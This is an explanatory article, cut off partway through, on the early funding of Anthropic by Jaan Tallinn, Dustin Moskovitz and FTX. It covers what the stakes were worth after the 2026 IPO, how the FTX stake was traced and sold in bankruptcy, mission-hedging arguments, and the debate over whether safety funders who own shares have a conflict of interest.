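# Early investment in Anthropic by Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and FTX, and the dispute over conflicts of interest

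## Who funded Anthropic in 2021, and what their shares became

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the Claude models. It is one of the few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In May 2021 it raised $124 million in its Series A, its first large sale of shares to private investors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led the round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both men were already funding research into the dangers of AI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million from his companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, and the shares that Tallinn and Moskovitz had bought were worth billions of dollars.

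These investments have drawn two complaints. One is that people who fear AI should not have helped start a frontier lab. The other is that Tallinn and Moskovitz are major funders of AI safety work, some of which involves judging companies like Anthropic, and owning part of Anthropic could bias that judgement.

### The founders and their quarrel with OpenAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they worried OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control a technology as powerful as AI. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Seven of those who left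 are counted as co-founders of Anthropic, where Dario became chief executive and Daniela president.

The founders had built the kind of AI system they were worried about. When Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A, it said the team's earlier work included GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had then released, and the "scaling laws", which describe how such models improve as developers add data, computing power and size. The founders wanted to do their safety research on large models, which are expensive to train, so the company, which described itself as a research outfit, needed $124 million before it had a product. It said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" and expected to concentrate on research in the near term.

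Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It still has shares, and anyone who invested in it came to own part of it, unlike a donor who makes a grant to a charity and gets nothing back.

### Why donors were paying for AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Much of its early money went to cheap, well-tested help for very poor people, such as bed nets against malaria. Its followers compare causes by how much is at stake, whether extra money would change anything, and how many people already work on the problem.

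AI risk does well on that test if one accepts the premises. A machine more capable than people, pursuing something its makers did not intend, might kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Even a small chance of that is a very large expected loss, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was paid to try to prevent it. A donor who found the danger credible, and thought such early research could help, could therefore hope that a modest grant would make a large difference.

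Anthropic hired from the same circles. Nolan writes that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The founders were interested in this way of thinking before they started the company. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

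### Tallinn and Moskovitz

Tallinn became concerned about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had argued since the 2000s that a machine smarter than humans could destroy them. He was already worried about AI when he invested in DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, before he backed Anthropic. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, and he gives much of his AI safety money through a grant programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

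Moskovitz gives on a larger scale and across more causes. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up a foundation called Good Ventures, which takes its advice from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. In 2017 it backed OpenAI, then a nonprofit, with a $30 million grant. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article whose opening is reposted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

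Both investors are often called "EA-linked", but the label fits Moskovitz better. The Times article describes him as "deeply involved" in the movement and as the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, and Open Philanthropy has been one of the movement's main sources of money. Tallinn's ties to the movement are looser. He became concerned about threats to human survival through Yudkowsky's circle, and his giving centres on them, with little for the movement's wider work on poverty or animals. Outsiders group the two men together partly because SFF and Open Philanthropy have funded some of the same organisations.

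### The Series A

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others while looking for investors in early 2021, according to *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Forbes.kz's Russian-language retelling of a Forbes article. Anthropic announced the funding round on 28 May. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, it named James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks from new technology. It said there were other investors too. So the lead investor was worried about AI, but not everyone who put in money was.

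The announcement does not include a valuation, how much each investor paid, or any information about votes. The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price and invests the most, but that does not establish how much Tallinn invested, and $124 million is only an upper limit on his investment.

Later reports put Anthropic's valuation in the round at $550 million. If that figure includes the $124 million raised, Anthropic's first outside investors together bought about 22.5% of the company. If it doesn't, the company was worth $674 million after the round and they bought about 18.4%. The founders and staff kept most of the rest.

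### Holden Karnofsky's part

Moskovitz had an unusually close connection to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with him and Tuna and was running it in 2021. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Mathews and Goldman report that he had once been Dario's roommate, and that he and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karnofsky also sat on the board of OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders had left, from 2017 to 2021.

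A critic of Anthropic claimed in a 2025 essay that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. This is plausible, since Moskovitz paid Karnofsky to think about where money could reduce the risk from AI, and Karnofsky knew the founders better than almost any outsider. But Mathews and Goldman describe the family and working ties in some detail and mention no such advice, and neither Karnofsky nor Moskovitz has confirmed it.

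If the claim is true, Karnofsky recommended a company in which his wife held a founder's stake. That would be a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because her stake could have biased his judgement, whether or not it did. However, Moskovitz almost certainly knew about the marriage, and he was investing for himself and Tuna. Anthropic's announcement names him personally and does not mention Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's tie to Anthropic grew closer in January 2025, when he joined the company to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its more powerful models.

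### The shares after the IPO

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for the IPO. They opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The next afternoon, with technology stocks falling generally, the price was down to about $85. It closed at $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which was 8.5% below the first day's close and 7% above the IPO price. The sale raised $81.3 billion at first and about $93.5 billion once the underwriting banks had taken up their option on extra shares, compared with the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had raised a few months before (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

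Reports of Anthropic's total value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, so comparing figures from different reports can wrongly suggest a crash. Pollard gives $1.5 trillion for the debut. For the first day's close, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gives $1.75 trillion, while Cameron gives $1.27 trillion for the same closing price. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives $1.6 trillion at the end of the week, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives about $1.1 trillion for that same Friday.

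Dividing each valuation by the share price at the time explains most of the differences. Pollard's, Huamani's and Dina's figures imply about 18 billion shares, while Cameron's and Quiroz-Gutierrez's imply about 13 billion. The lower count probably leaves out some category of stock, perhaps employees' options or the non-voting shares held by business partners. Nolan's later remark that the company had slipped from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion seems to combine the two counts. With 18 billion shares, a value of $1.1 trillion would mean a share price of about $61, far below any price in the first two days of trading.

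The share-trading firm Forge's page *Anthropic stock* lists a private round in May 2026 at $589.01 a share, which valued the company at $965 billion. Six months later the company was worth more but a share cost $83, so Anthropic must have split its stock, replacing each old share with several new ones. The May figures imply about 1.64 billion shares. There were 18 billion in November, including about 1.4 billion newly issued shares, based on the $117 billion that Zinner says the company kept from the IPO and a private sale alongside it, at $83 a share. The remaining 16.6 billion is about ten times the May count, which fits a ten-for-one split well. The split would not have changed the value of an early investor's holding.

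An estimate attributed to Forbes valued Tallinn's holding at $18.3 billion at the first day's close. At $97.17 a share, that is about 188 million shares, or roughly 1% of the company on the larger share count. By the following evening they would have been worth about $16.7 billion. Each of the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, holds between 237 and 241 million shares, so Tallinn would own about four-fifths as much as any of them. His stake would be not far short of those of Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, two large venture capital firms whose holdings Dina puts at $25 billion each.

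Tallinn's one per cent is much smaller than the roughly one-fifth of the company sold in the round. Most of the difference is probably due to dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. Anthropic has issued many shares to later investors and staff. Tallinn also bought only part of the round, and he may have sold shares since. Nobody can calculate his return without knowing how much he invested. The company's value rose about 2,700-fold, from a reported $550 million to $1.5 trillion at the IPO, but a share bought in 2021 gained considerably less because of dilution.

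A stake of this size would also bring little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, describes a structure in which a company belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the board. An outside investor with 1% splits the remaining votes with all the other shareholders. American securities rules require a company going public to list holders of more than 5% of its voting stock, along with its directors, senior executives and anyone selling in the offering. A passive holder of 1% can stay off that list, which is partly why the public has to rely on estimates.

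Moskovitz's stake is harder to estimate. The Times article says only that the stake, which he and Tuna moved into a nonprofit in early 2025, would be worth "billions of dollars", which could mean a tenth as much as Tallinn's or just as much. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, a role that let him attend board meetings but not vote, so he had a closer view of the company than most shareholders.

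## FTX's $500 million stake, from purchase to sale in bankruptcy

In April 2022, less than a year after its Series A, Anthropic had about 40 employees and announced a $580 million Series B to build infrastructure for experiments on large models. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. He ran FTX, an exchange where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency, and had founded Alameda Research, a trading firm. Anthropic named five other investors: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda; Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering; and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, who had all invested in the Series A.

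Bankman-Fried's companies provided about $500 million of the roughly $580 million raised. He was an effective altruist and shared the founders' interest in AI safety, so Anthropic could take a very large investment from someone who seemed to have the same concerns.

### The owner of the shares and the date of the purchase

The shares belonged to Alameda Research Ventures, a company in the Alameda group. The company later changed its name to Clifton Bay Investments, so reports on the bankruptcy name Clifton Bay as the owner.

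Sources give different dates for FTX's purchase of its Anthropic shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives 2021, and Unchained, reporting on a court filing, says Clifton Bay paid $500 million in October 2021. *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter from US prosecutors to the trial judge, dates the investment to April 2022.

Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) lists an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021 and a purchase agreement of the same date, amended on 4 March and 27 April 2022. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) is a contract under which an investor pays for shares that the company will issue later, usually at its next funding round. Alameda therefore committed itself in October 2021 and later received Series B shares. The records leave some doubt about when the cash moved, but it was probably April 2022, because prosecutors,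 who had the bank records, give that month and the last amendment was signed then.

### Why the shares carried no vote

Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), that Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety. But Amodei saw enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's later conduct was far worse than he had imagined.

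Amodei was speaking after the fraud had come out, when any founder would want to have been wary. Still, wariness seems the best explanation for the terms, because an investor who supplies more than four-fifths of a round would normally expect votes and quite possibly a board seat.

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, people on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the question *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, and one wondered whether a new owner of the stake would get a board seat. FTX's shares were non-voting, so it had no control over Anthropic to pass on.

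### How customers' deposits paid for the stake

FTX's customers sent dollars to bank accounts, some of which belonged to Alameda, and saw a matching balance on the exchange. Alameda spent dollars from those accounts while the balances on the exchange stayed the same. Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, reconstructed the flows for the prosecution. According to his slides in *FTX Failure*, by June 2022 FTX owed customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency and the accounts held $2.3 billion. The $500 million for Anthropic was part of the missing $9 billion.

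Easton testified at Bankman-Fried's trial in New York in October 2023. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing by FTX customers in the bankruptcy case, includes the transcript as an attachment. Prosecutors first showed a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried suggested wiring $500 million to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures account. Easton then traced the money for the jury. It started as customer deposits in a series of Alameda accounts, moved to an Alameda account that did not hold customer funds, and went from there to Anthropic. Viewed alone, the last transfer would have looked like Alameda spending its own money.

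Easton described the full $500 million invested in Anthropic as customer funds. According to the customers' filing, Bankman-Fried confirmed this in his testimony. For some other investments, Easton could show only that part of the money came from customers. For example, Alameda put $300 million into the investment firm K5, but the accounts it paid from had also received $127 million from other sources, so at least $173 million must have come from customers.

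### What the jury could not hear

During the trial, Anthropic was seeking new investment at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, which made FTX's stake look like a very good purchase. Prosecutors asked the judge, Lewis Kaplan, to keep the stake's current value from the jury, and the defence objected. Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* reports that the prosecution had portrayed Bankman-Fried's financial decisions as reckless, and that his lawyers argued jurors needed to know how well the Anthropic investment had turned out.

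Kaplan ruled for the prosecution and barred any "evidence or argument about the current value of certain investments", according to his order as quoted by Varinder Singh in *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit*. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In April 2026, while a separate appeal was pending, Kaplan refused him a new trial (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). Kaplan wrote that the supposedly new facts were in substance ones he had excluded from the trial, in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer Molly White.

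The court ruled as it did on Anthropic because fraud is complete once someone takes money intending to misuse it. Prosecutors cited cases in which courts held that repaying the money later, or sincerely believing that an investment would cover the loss, was no defence.

I think most people would reach the same view without the case law.

Customers had given FTX dollars to trade with or withdraw, not to invest in a start-up. They would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, but nobody had promised them a share of any gain. When they asked for their money in November 2022, part of it was in private shares that nobody could sell quickly. The stake's rise in value was also luck from their point of view. Prosecutors pointed out that investors had valued FTX itself at around $32 billion in 2022, and its shares were worth nothing a year later.

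Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued before his sentencing that the "money has always been available", according to Unchained (2024). However, customers could not get it when they wanted it, and full repayment would not necessarily replace the cryptocurrency they had held. John Dorsey, the bankruptcy judge, ruled in January 2024 that each claim was worth what FTX had owed on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The cryptocurrency solana traded at $16 that day, about 9% of its price in April 2024, according to Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024), so a customer who had held one token had a claim for $16 when buying it back would have cost nearly $180.

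### The sale

FTX's new managers, led by John Ray, had to use the bankrupt companies' assets, known as the bankruptcy estate, to repay creditors under the court's supervision. In early February 2024 they asked Dorsey for permission to sell the Anthropic stake, by then 7.84% of the company, through an auction or private sales. Unchained reports that they wanted to take advantage of the enthusiasm for AI and sell before Anthropic issued more shares.

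Kavuri and colleagues objected that the shares were not FTX's to sell. They relied on a constructive trust, under which a court treats someone who has wrongly acquired property as holding it for the rightful owner. Easton's tracing gave them good evidence. If they were right, the shares belonged to the exchange's customers, and FTX's other creditors had no claim on them. They asked Dorsey to refuse the sale, or at least to have the estate keep the proceeds in a separate account until ownership was settled.

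Under a compromise that let the sale go ahead, buyers took the shares "free and clear" of other people's claims, so any right the customers had could attach only to the cash from the sale. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* (2024) reports that Dorsey approved the sale at a hearing on 22 February. The court entered its written order a week later.

On 22 March the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake to 24 buyers at $30.0045 a share. ATIC Third International Investment Company, owned by Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, bought $500 million worth, more than half of the shares on offer. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had worked, bought $100 million worth, and its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, bought another $20 million worth for himself. Fidelity funds bought $45 million worth. Three philanthropic organisations,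 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, together bought about $7.5 million worth, less than 1% of the total.

The estate sold the rest by the start of June. The largest buyer was the venture capital firm G Squared, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale*.

| Sale | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
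| March 2024 | 29.5 million | $30.00 | $884 million | ATIC (Mubadala), $500 million |
| By June 2024 | about 15.1 million | about $30 | $452 million | G Squared, about $135 million |
| Total | about 44.5 million | about $30 | about $1.34 billion | |

Binance (2024) repeats a claim from a post that the $1.3 billion was a gain. That figure was the total proceeds, and the gain after subtracting the original $500 million was about $836 million.

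### The return, and the effect of dilution

FTX had paid about $11.23 for each of its 44.5 million shares. The two-thirds sold in March had cost about $331 million and brought in $884 million, or 2.7 times as much. The remaining third sold for about the same price per share, so the whole stake also brought in about 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

Anthropic's value rose faster than that. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* gives a valuation of $3.4 billion when Bankman-Fried invested, so $500 million would be 14.7% of the company. Big Technology reports a stake of 13.56%, and the Effective Altruism Forum discussion mentions a $4 billion valuation, which would make the stake 12.5%. At $30 a share, a 7.84% stake of 44.5 million shares values the company at about $17 billion, five times the Axios figure.

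The stake's percentage fell because of dilution. The total number of shares had to grow by almost 90% for the stake to fall from 14.7% to 7.84%, or by about 73% if the stake started at 13.56%.

### What the shares would have fetched at the IPO

An apparent ten-for-one split in 2026 would have turned FTX's 44.5 million shares into about 445 million. At the IPO price of $83 each, they would have been worth about $37 billion, which is roughly 28 times what the estate received, or about $36 billion more. Ignoring the split gives a value of $3.7 billion, which is far too low.

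This estimate assumes that Anthropic did not also split its shares between the 2024 sales and May 2026. A further two-for-one split would double it to $74 billion. The upper limit is about $117 billion, or 7.84% of the company's roughly $1.5 trillion value at the IPO price, but FTX's stake could have been worth that much only if Anthropic had issued no new shares after January 2024. Anthropic issued many. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, that round alone gave new investors about 6.7% of the company.

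### Why the estate could not simply have waited

The IPO came two years and eight months after the March sale, and four years after FTX went bankrupt. When the estate sold, customers had been without their money for more than a year. Ray's team had a duty to repay them and could not know that Anthropic would go public at such a price, or at all.

Dorsey's ruling on the value of claims also gave creditors little reason to want the estate to wait before selling its Anthropic shares. It fixed their claims in dollars, so they could lose money if the shares fell but would gain only a limited amount if the shares rose sharply. Once the estate had repaid them with any interest due, any surplus could have gone to FTX's shareholders. Axios names the venture capital firms Sequoia and Paradigm as possible beneficiaries.

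The price of $30 a share was not obviously bad in 2024. Anthropic had been seeking money at a valuation of about $18 billion a few months earlier, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, close to the $17 billion implied by the sale. The March agreement also let the estate bring in higher bidders until the court approved the deal, and cut the lowest-paying buyers' allocations to make room for them, so investors who thought the shares were worth more could have offered more than $30.

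## Should people worried about AI have invested in Anthropic?

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic when he invested in it. He was glad to see a lab focused on safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up AI development. He has since explained his decision in interviews and, in 2025, in an online exchange with critics.

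### Tallinn's case for investing

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". The displacement argument is that a start-up sells a limited number of shares in each round, so every share a worried investor buys is one that a purely commercial investor can't. Tallinn said on the podcast Manifold in 2024 that he also wanted a voice in the companies he invested in and tried not to speed them up. He described himself as "always like a small investor", which is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first round.

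The displacement argument only works if other investors would have funded Anthropic. Otherwise, Tallinn displaced no one and helped a new lab get started. He wrote in 2025 that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capital firms would have backed Anthropic from the start in most alternative histories. Even if he is right, a displaced investor may put the money into a different AI company, so displacement can give one lab better owners without reducing the total amount of money going into AI.

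Tallinn's other two reasons are about what he does with his gains. He described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth the most.

### The plan that failed

In the 2023 interview Tallinn said that "Plan A failed". Plan A was to steer AI towards safety by investing in the companies that build it, and he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He saw a mismatch between their private concern and their reluctance to act publicly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy.

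So Tallinn's verdict was about influence. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, though he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems. Two years later, he still defended using AI profits to pay for safety work.

He claimed even less influence on Manifold in April 2026, saying that each stakeholder's voice at Anthropic had shrunk as the company grew and that he couldn't make any AI company do something it didn't want to do. The case for investing therefore rests mostly on the money.

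### Mission hedging

Economists have a version of Tallinn's argument about money. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) proposed "mission hedging", in which a charity deliberately holds shares in companies it opposes. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might own more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, giving the foundation more money when there is more cancer to prevent.

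In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, then an event changes both the returns on its shares and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. Hedging helps if a dollar does more good when the harm is greater. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

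Moving a little of the endowment from asset *k* to asset *j* changes the expected benefit at the rate

a₀ Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ) + a₀ E[U] E[rⱼ − rₖ]

Here a₀ is the size of the endowment, U is the good that one more dollar would do, and r is an asset's return. The first term is the hedge, which is positive if *j* tends to beat *k* when a dollar does more good. The second term is ordinary investing, which favours the asset with the higher expected return.

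As an invented example, suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. A donor can hold either a stake in an AI company that pays $300 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, or an index fund that pays $150 million in both cases.

| | Fast progress (3 per dollar) | Slow progress (1 per dollar) | Expected good, in millions of units |
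|---|---|---|---|
| AI stake | $300 million | $0 | ½ × 900 + ½ × 0 = 450 |
| Index fund | $150 million | $150 million | ½ × 450 + ½ × 150 = 300 |

The stake and the fund both pay $150 million on average, so the second term in the formula is zero and the stake's whole advantage comes from the hedge. That advantage shrinks if the best projects can't use all the extra money. If the second $150 million in the fast case did only 1 unit of good per dollar, the stake and the fund would do the same amount of good on average.

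The example also assumes that the stake follows AI progress perfectly, but real shares don't. The 2022 essay *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* found a correlation of only about 0.2 between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns, using past data from many industries. In most of the scenarios it modelled, donors did better with a diversified portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money, than with a basket of AI shares. That comparison assumed the AI shares would earn no more than the market on average. An investor who thinks a particular start-up is underpriced has an ordinary financial reason to buy it, and much of Tallinn's gain probably came from being right that Anthropic was underpriced.

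### If the investment speeds AI up

Roth Tran's basic model assumes that the foundation's investment doesn't affect the amount of harm, though she relaxes this assumption later in the paper. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for shares that are already trading, because the buyer's money goes to the previous owner. In Columbia Business School's *Does divesting sin stocks really hurt targeted companies*, the researcher Rajgopal says that selling such shares doesn't really seem to hurt the company. But Tallinn and Moskovitz bought new shares, so Anthropic received the cash and could spend it on computing power.

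Suppose buying the AI stake in the example raises the chance of fast progress from 50% to 51%. The stake's score rises to 459 because it pays out slightly more often, but that score is wrong because it leaves out the harm that fast progress might do, which the donor was trying to prevent. The stake is now 159 ahead of the fund, so the one-point increase cancels its advantage if fast progress is worse than slow progress by 15,900 million units. That is the good that about $16 billion of safety spending would do in the slow case. Someone who thinks fast progress makes human extinction noticeably more likely would put the harm far higher, and for them even a small speed-up would outweigh the gains.

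### Selling in time

A donor must also be able to sell the shares while the money can still help. If the donor in the example can sell only a fraction *f* of the stake in time, the stake's score falls to 450*f*. The index fund scores 300, so it scores higher than the stake if *f* is less than two-thirds.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn acknowledged in 2025 that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving. He wrote that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds would not work too well if powerful AI arrived very soon. When a critic asked why SFF's evaluators had been unable to make some of the grants they wanted, he named liquidity and cryptocurrency prices among the reasons, and added that SFF's published list left out about half his giving.

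The IPO gave Tallinn's shares a public market five and a half years after he invested, but he may not have been able to sell them at once. Existing shareholders in an IPO usually agree not to sell during a lock-up period, commonly 180 days. On that schedule, Anthropic's early investors would have to wait until the middle of May 2027, when many of them might want to sell at the same time, which could push the price down. Tallinn told Manifold in April 2026 that he expected AI to become extremely dangerous in years rather than decades, though he was very unsure. If he is right, a six-month wait probably leaves him time to spend much of the money, but his policy would have failed if the dangerous period had come in 2025.

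### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. He also did not want to contribute to something he thought would increase the risk of catastrophe, or to become biased in Anthropic's favour.

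He suspected that Anthropic had invited people from the AI safety and effective altruism communities to invest partly to gain their implicit endorsement. As he remembers the terms, small investors like him would have bought in through a separate company whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI. If so, most of the investors who were worried about AI would have had no vote, although Tallinn's position as lead investor was different.

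Tallinn replied that the risk of signalling approval had given him pause too, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky around the time he invested. But a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better to him.

Tallinn also accepted part of the criticism. Each worried investor may be right that their own refusal would change nothing, but if they all reason that way, a lab can raise a whole round from people who are afraid of it. Tallinn thought this objection was fair if people should choose a policy for everyone in their position, an idea he associated with functional decision theory. Wei Dai answered that he wasn't relying on that theory, and doubted that people are similar enough for one person's choice to stand for another's. The objection still applies in practice without the theory, because the few wealthy people worried about AI mostly knew each other and could have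 agreed not to invest.

Wei Dai has said he doesn't regret missing the profits. He finds it hard to identify people or projects he is confident would do more good than harm with the money. This challenges the idea that a richer donor can do more for safety. In the example, a dollar spent on safety was worth 3 or 1, but some real grants may have negative value. Tallinn shares some of this worry, and told Manifold that much technical safety research has also helped companies make AI more capable.

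### Remmelt Ellen's objection

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Ellen was more concerned about the community around them, because Anthropic might have lost many of its supporters and recruits if people worried about AI had treated a new lab as a danger. Ellen accepted that this would have alienated the founders and lost the community influence and money, but thought it would still have been better to coordinate against another company trying to build highly general AI.

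Tallinn rejected the claim about funding. He wrote that without investors like him, the founders would have had no more difficulty setting up the company or raising as much money, perhaps even at a better price. In his view, they chose such investors because they didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. He found it plausible, but unclear, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with recruitment. Many of Anthropic's early employees did come from the AI safety community, but they may have joined because they already knew and trusted the founders, in which case the investors' names would have made little difference.

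Ellen then conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway, and made a more modest proposal. If Tallinn thinks a company might do more harm than good but invests because others would fund it regardless, he could publish his concerns first. Engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for, and outsiders could hold the executives to account. Tallinn replied that he could hardly remember having such concerns about a start-up outside AI. That doesn't answer the proposal, since Anthropic is an AI company and he did have concerns about it. Publishing them in 2021 would have had little downside for him, unless the founders had responded by choosing another investor. It would also have weakened the signal of approval that troubled Wei Dai.

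### Would Anthropic have found the money anyway?

Other companies started by people from OpenAI have raised a lot of money from ordinary investors. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. A 2025 headline in Gwern's *‘Anthropic’ directory* lists Alphabet and Nvidia among its investors. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Anthropic had raised $300 million from Google by early 2023, and it raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

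These sums are less helpful than they look, because they all came, or at least became public, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Investors knew by then that a chatbot could attract an enormous audience, whereas Tallinn had to decide in 2021.

Two earlier funding rounds are closer comparisons. Covariant, a robotics company founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $80 million in July 2021, two months after Anthropic's Series A, although it was four years old and had paying customers. Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president, launched in April 2022 with $65 million. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, so they could probably have raised close to the $124 million they raised in the Series A from venture capitalists alone, though it might have taken longer or come with more commercial pressure.

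The Series B money would have been harder to replace, because few investors were offering that much to a company with no product. The round was about nine times as large as the one Adept launched with that same month, and most of the money came from Bankman-Fried's companies. If anyone linked to effective altruism sped Anthropic up by providing money it couldn't easily have found elsewhere, it was more likely Bankman-Fried than Tallinn or Moskovitz.

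None of this can show how quickly Anthropic would have grown with different backers. Start-ups that failed to raise money are much less visible than those that succeeded, so fundraising looks easier than it was. The founders might also have turned down venture capital on the terms available, or accepted it and released products sooner. Even a short delay could have mattered, since Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022, probably before it had spent much of FTX's money.

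A delay at Anthropic might have slowed the whole field, or it might have left OpenAI and Google moving at the same pace with less competition. Tallinn's account of the race gives some support to the first possibility. He told Manifold in 2026 that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and others.

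## Do the shares compromise the investors' safety funding?

Regardless of how the investments affected the pace of AI, they gave Tallinn and Moskovitz a conflict of interest as funders of AI safety work. People disagree about whether the shares bias them, and in which direction. The question doesn't apply to FTX because it no longer holds any shares.

### Three views of the shares

Some people in the AI safety and effective altruism communities think the shares soften criticism of Anthropic. The donors may judge the company too kindly, a bias Wei Dai wanted to avoid when he declined to invest. Their grantees may also keep quiet for fear of losing money, even if the donors would never punish them. A group that loses one big funder may struggle to find another. Coefficient Giving itself admitted in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", according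 to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says her group gets no funding from Coefficient Giving "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

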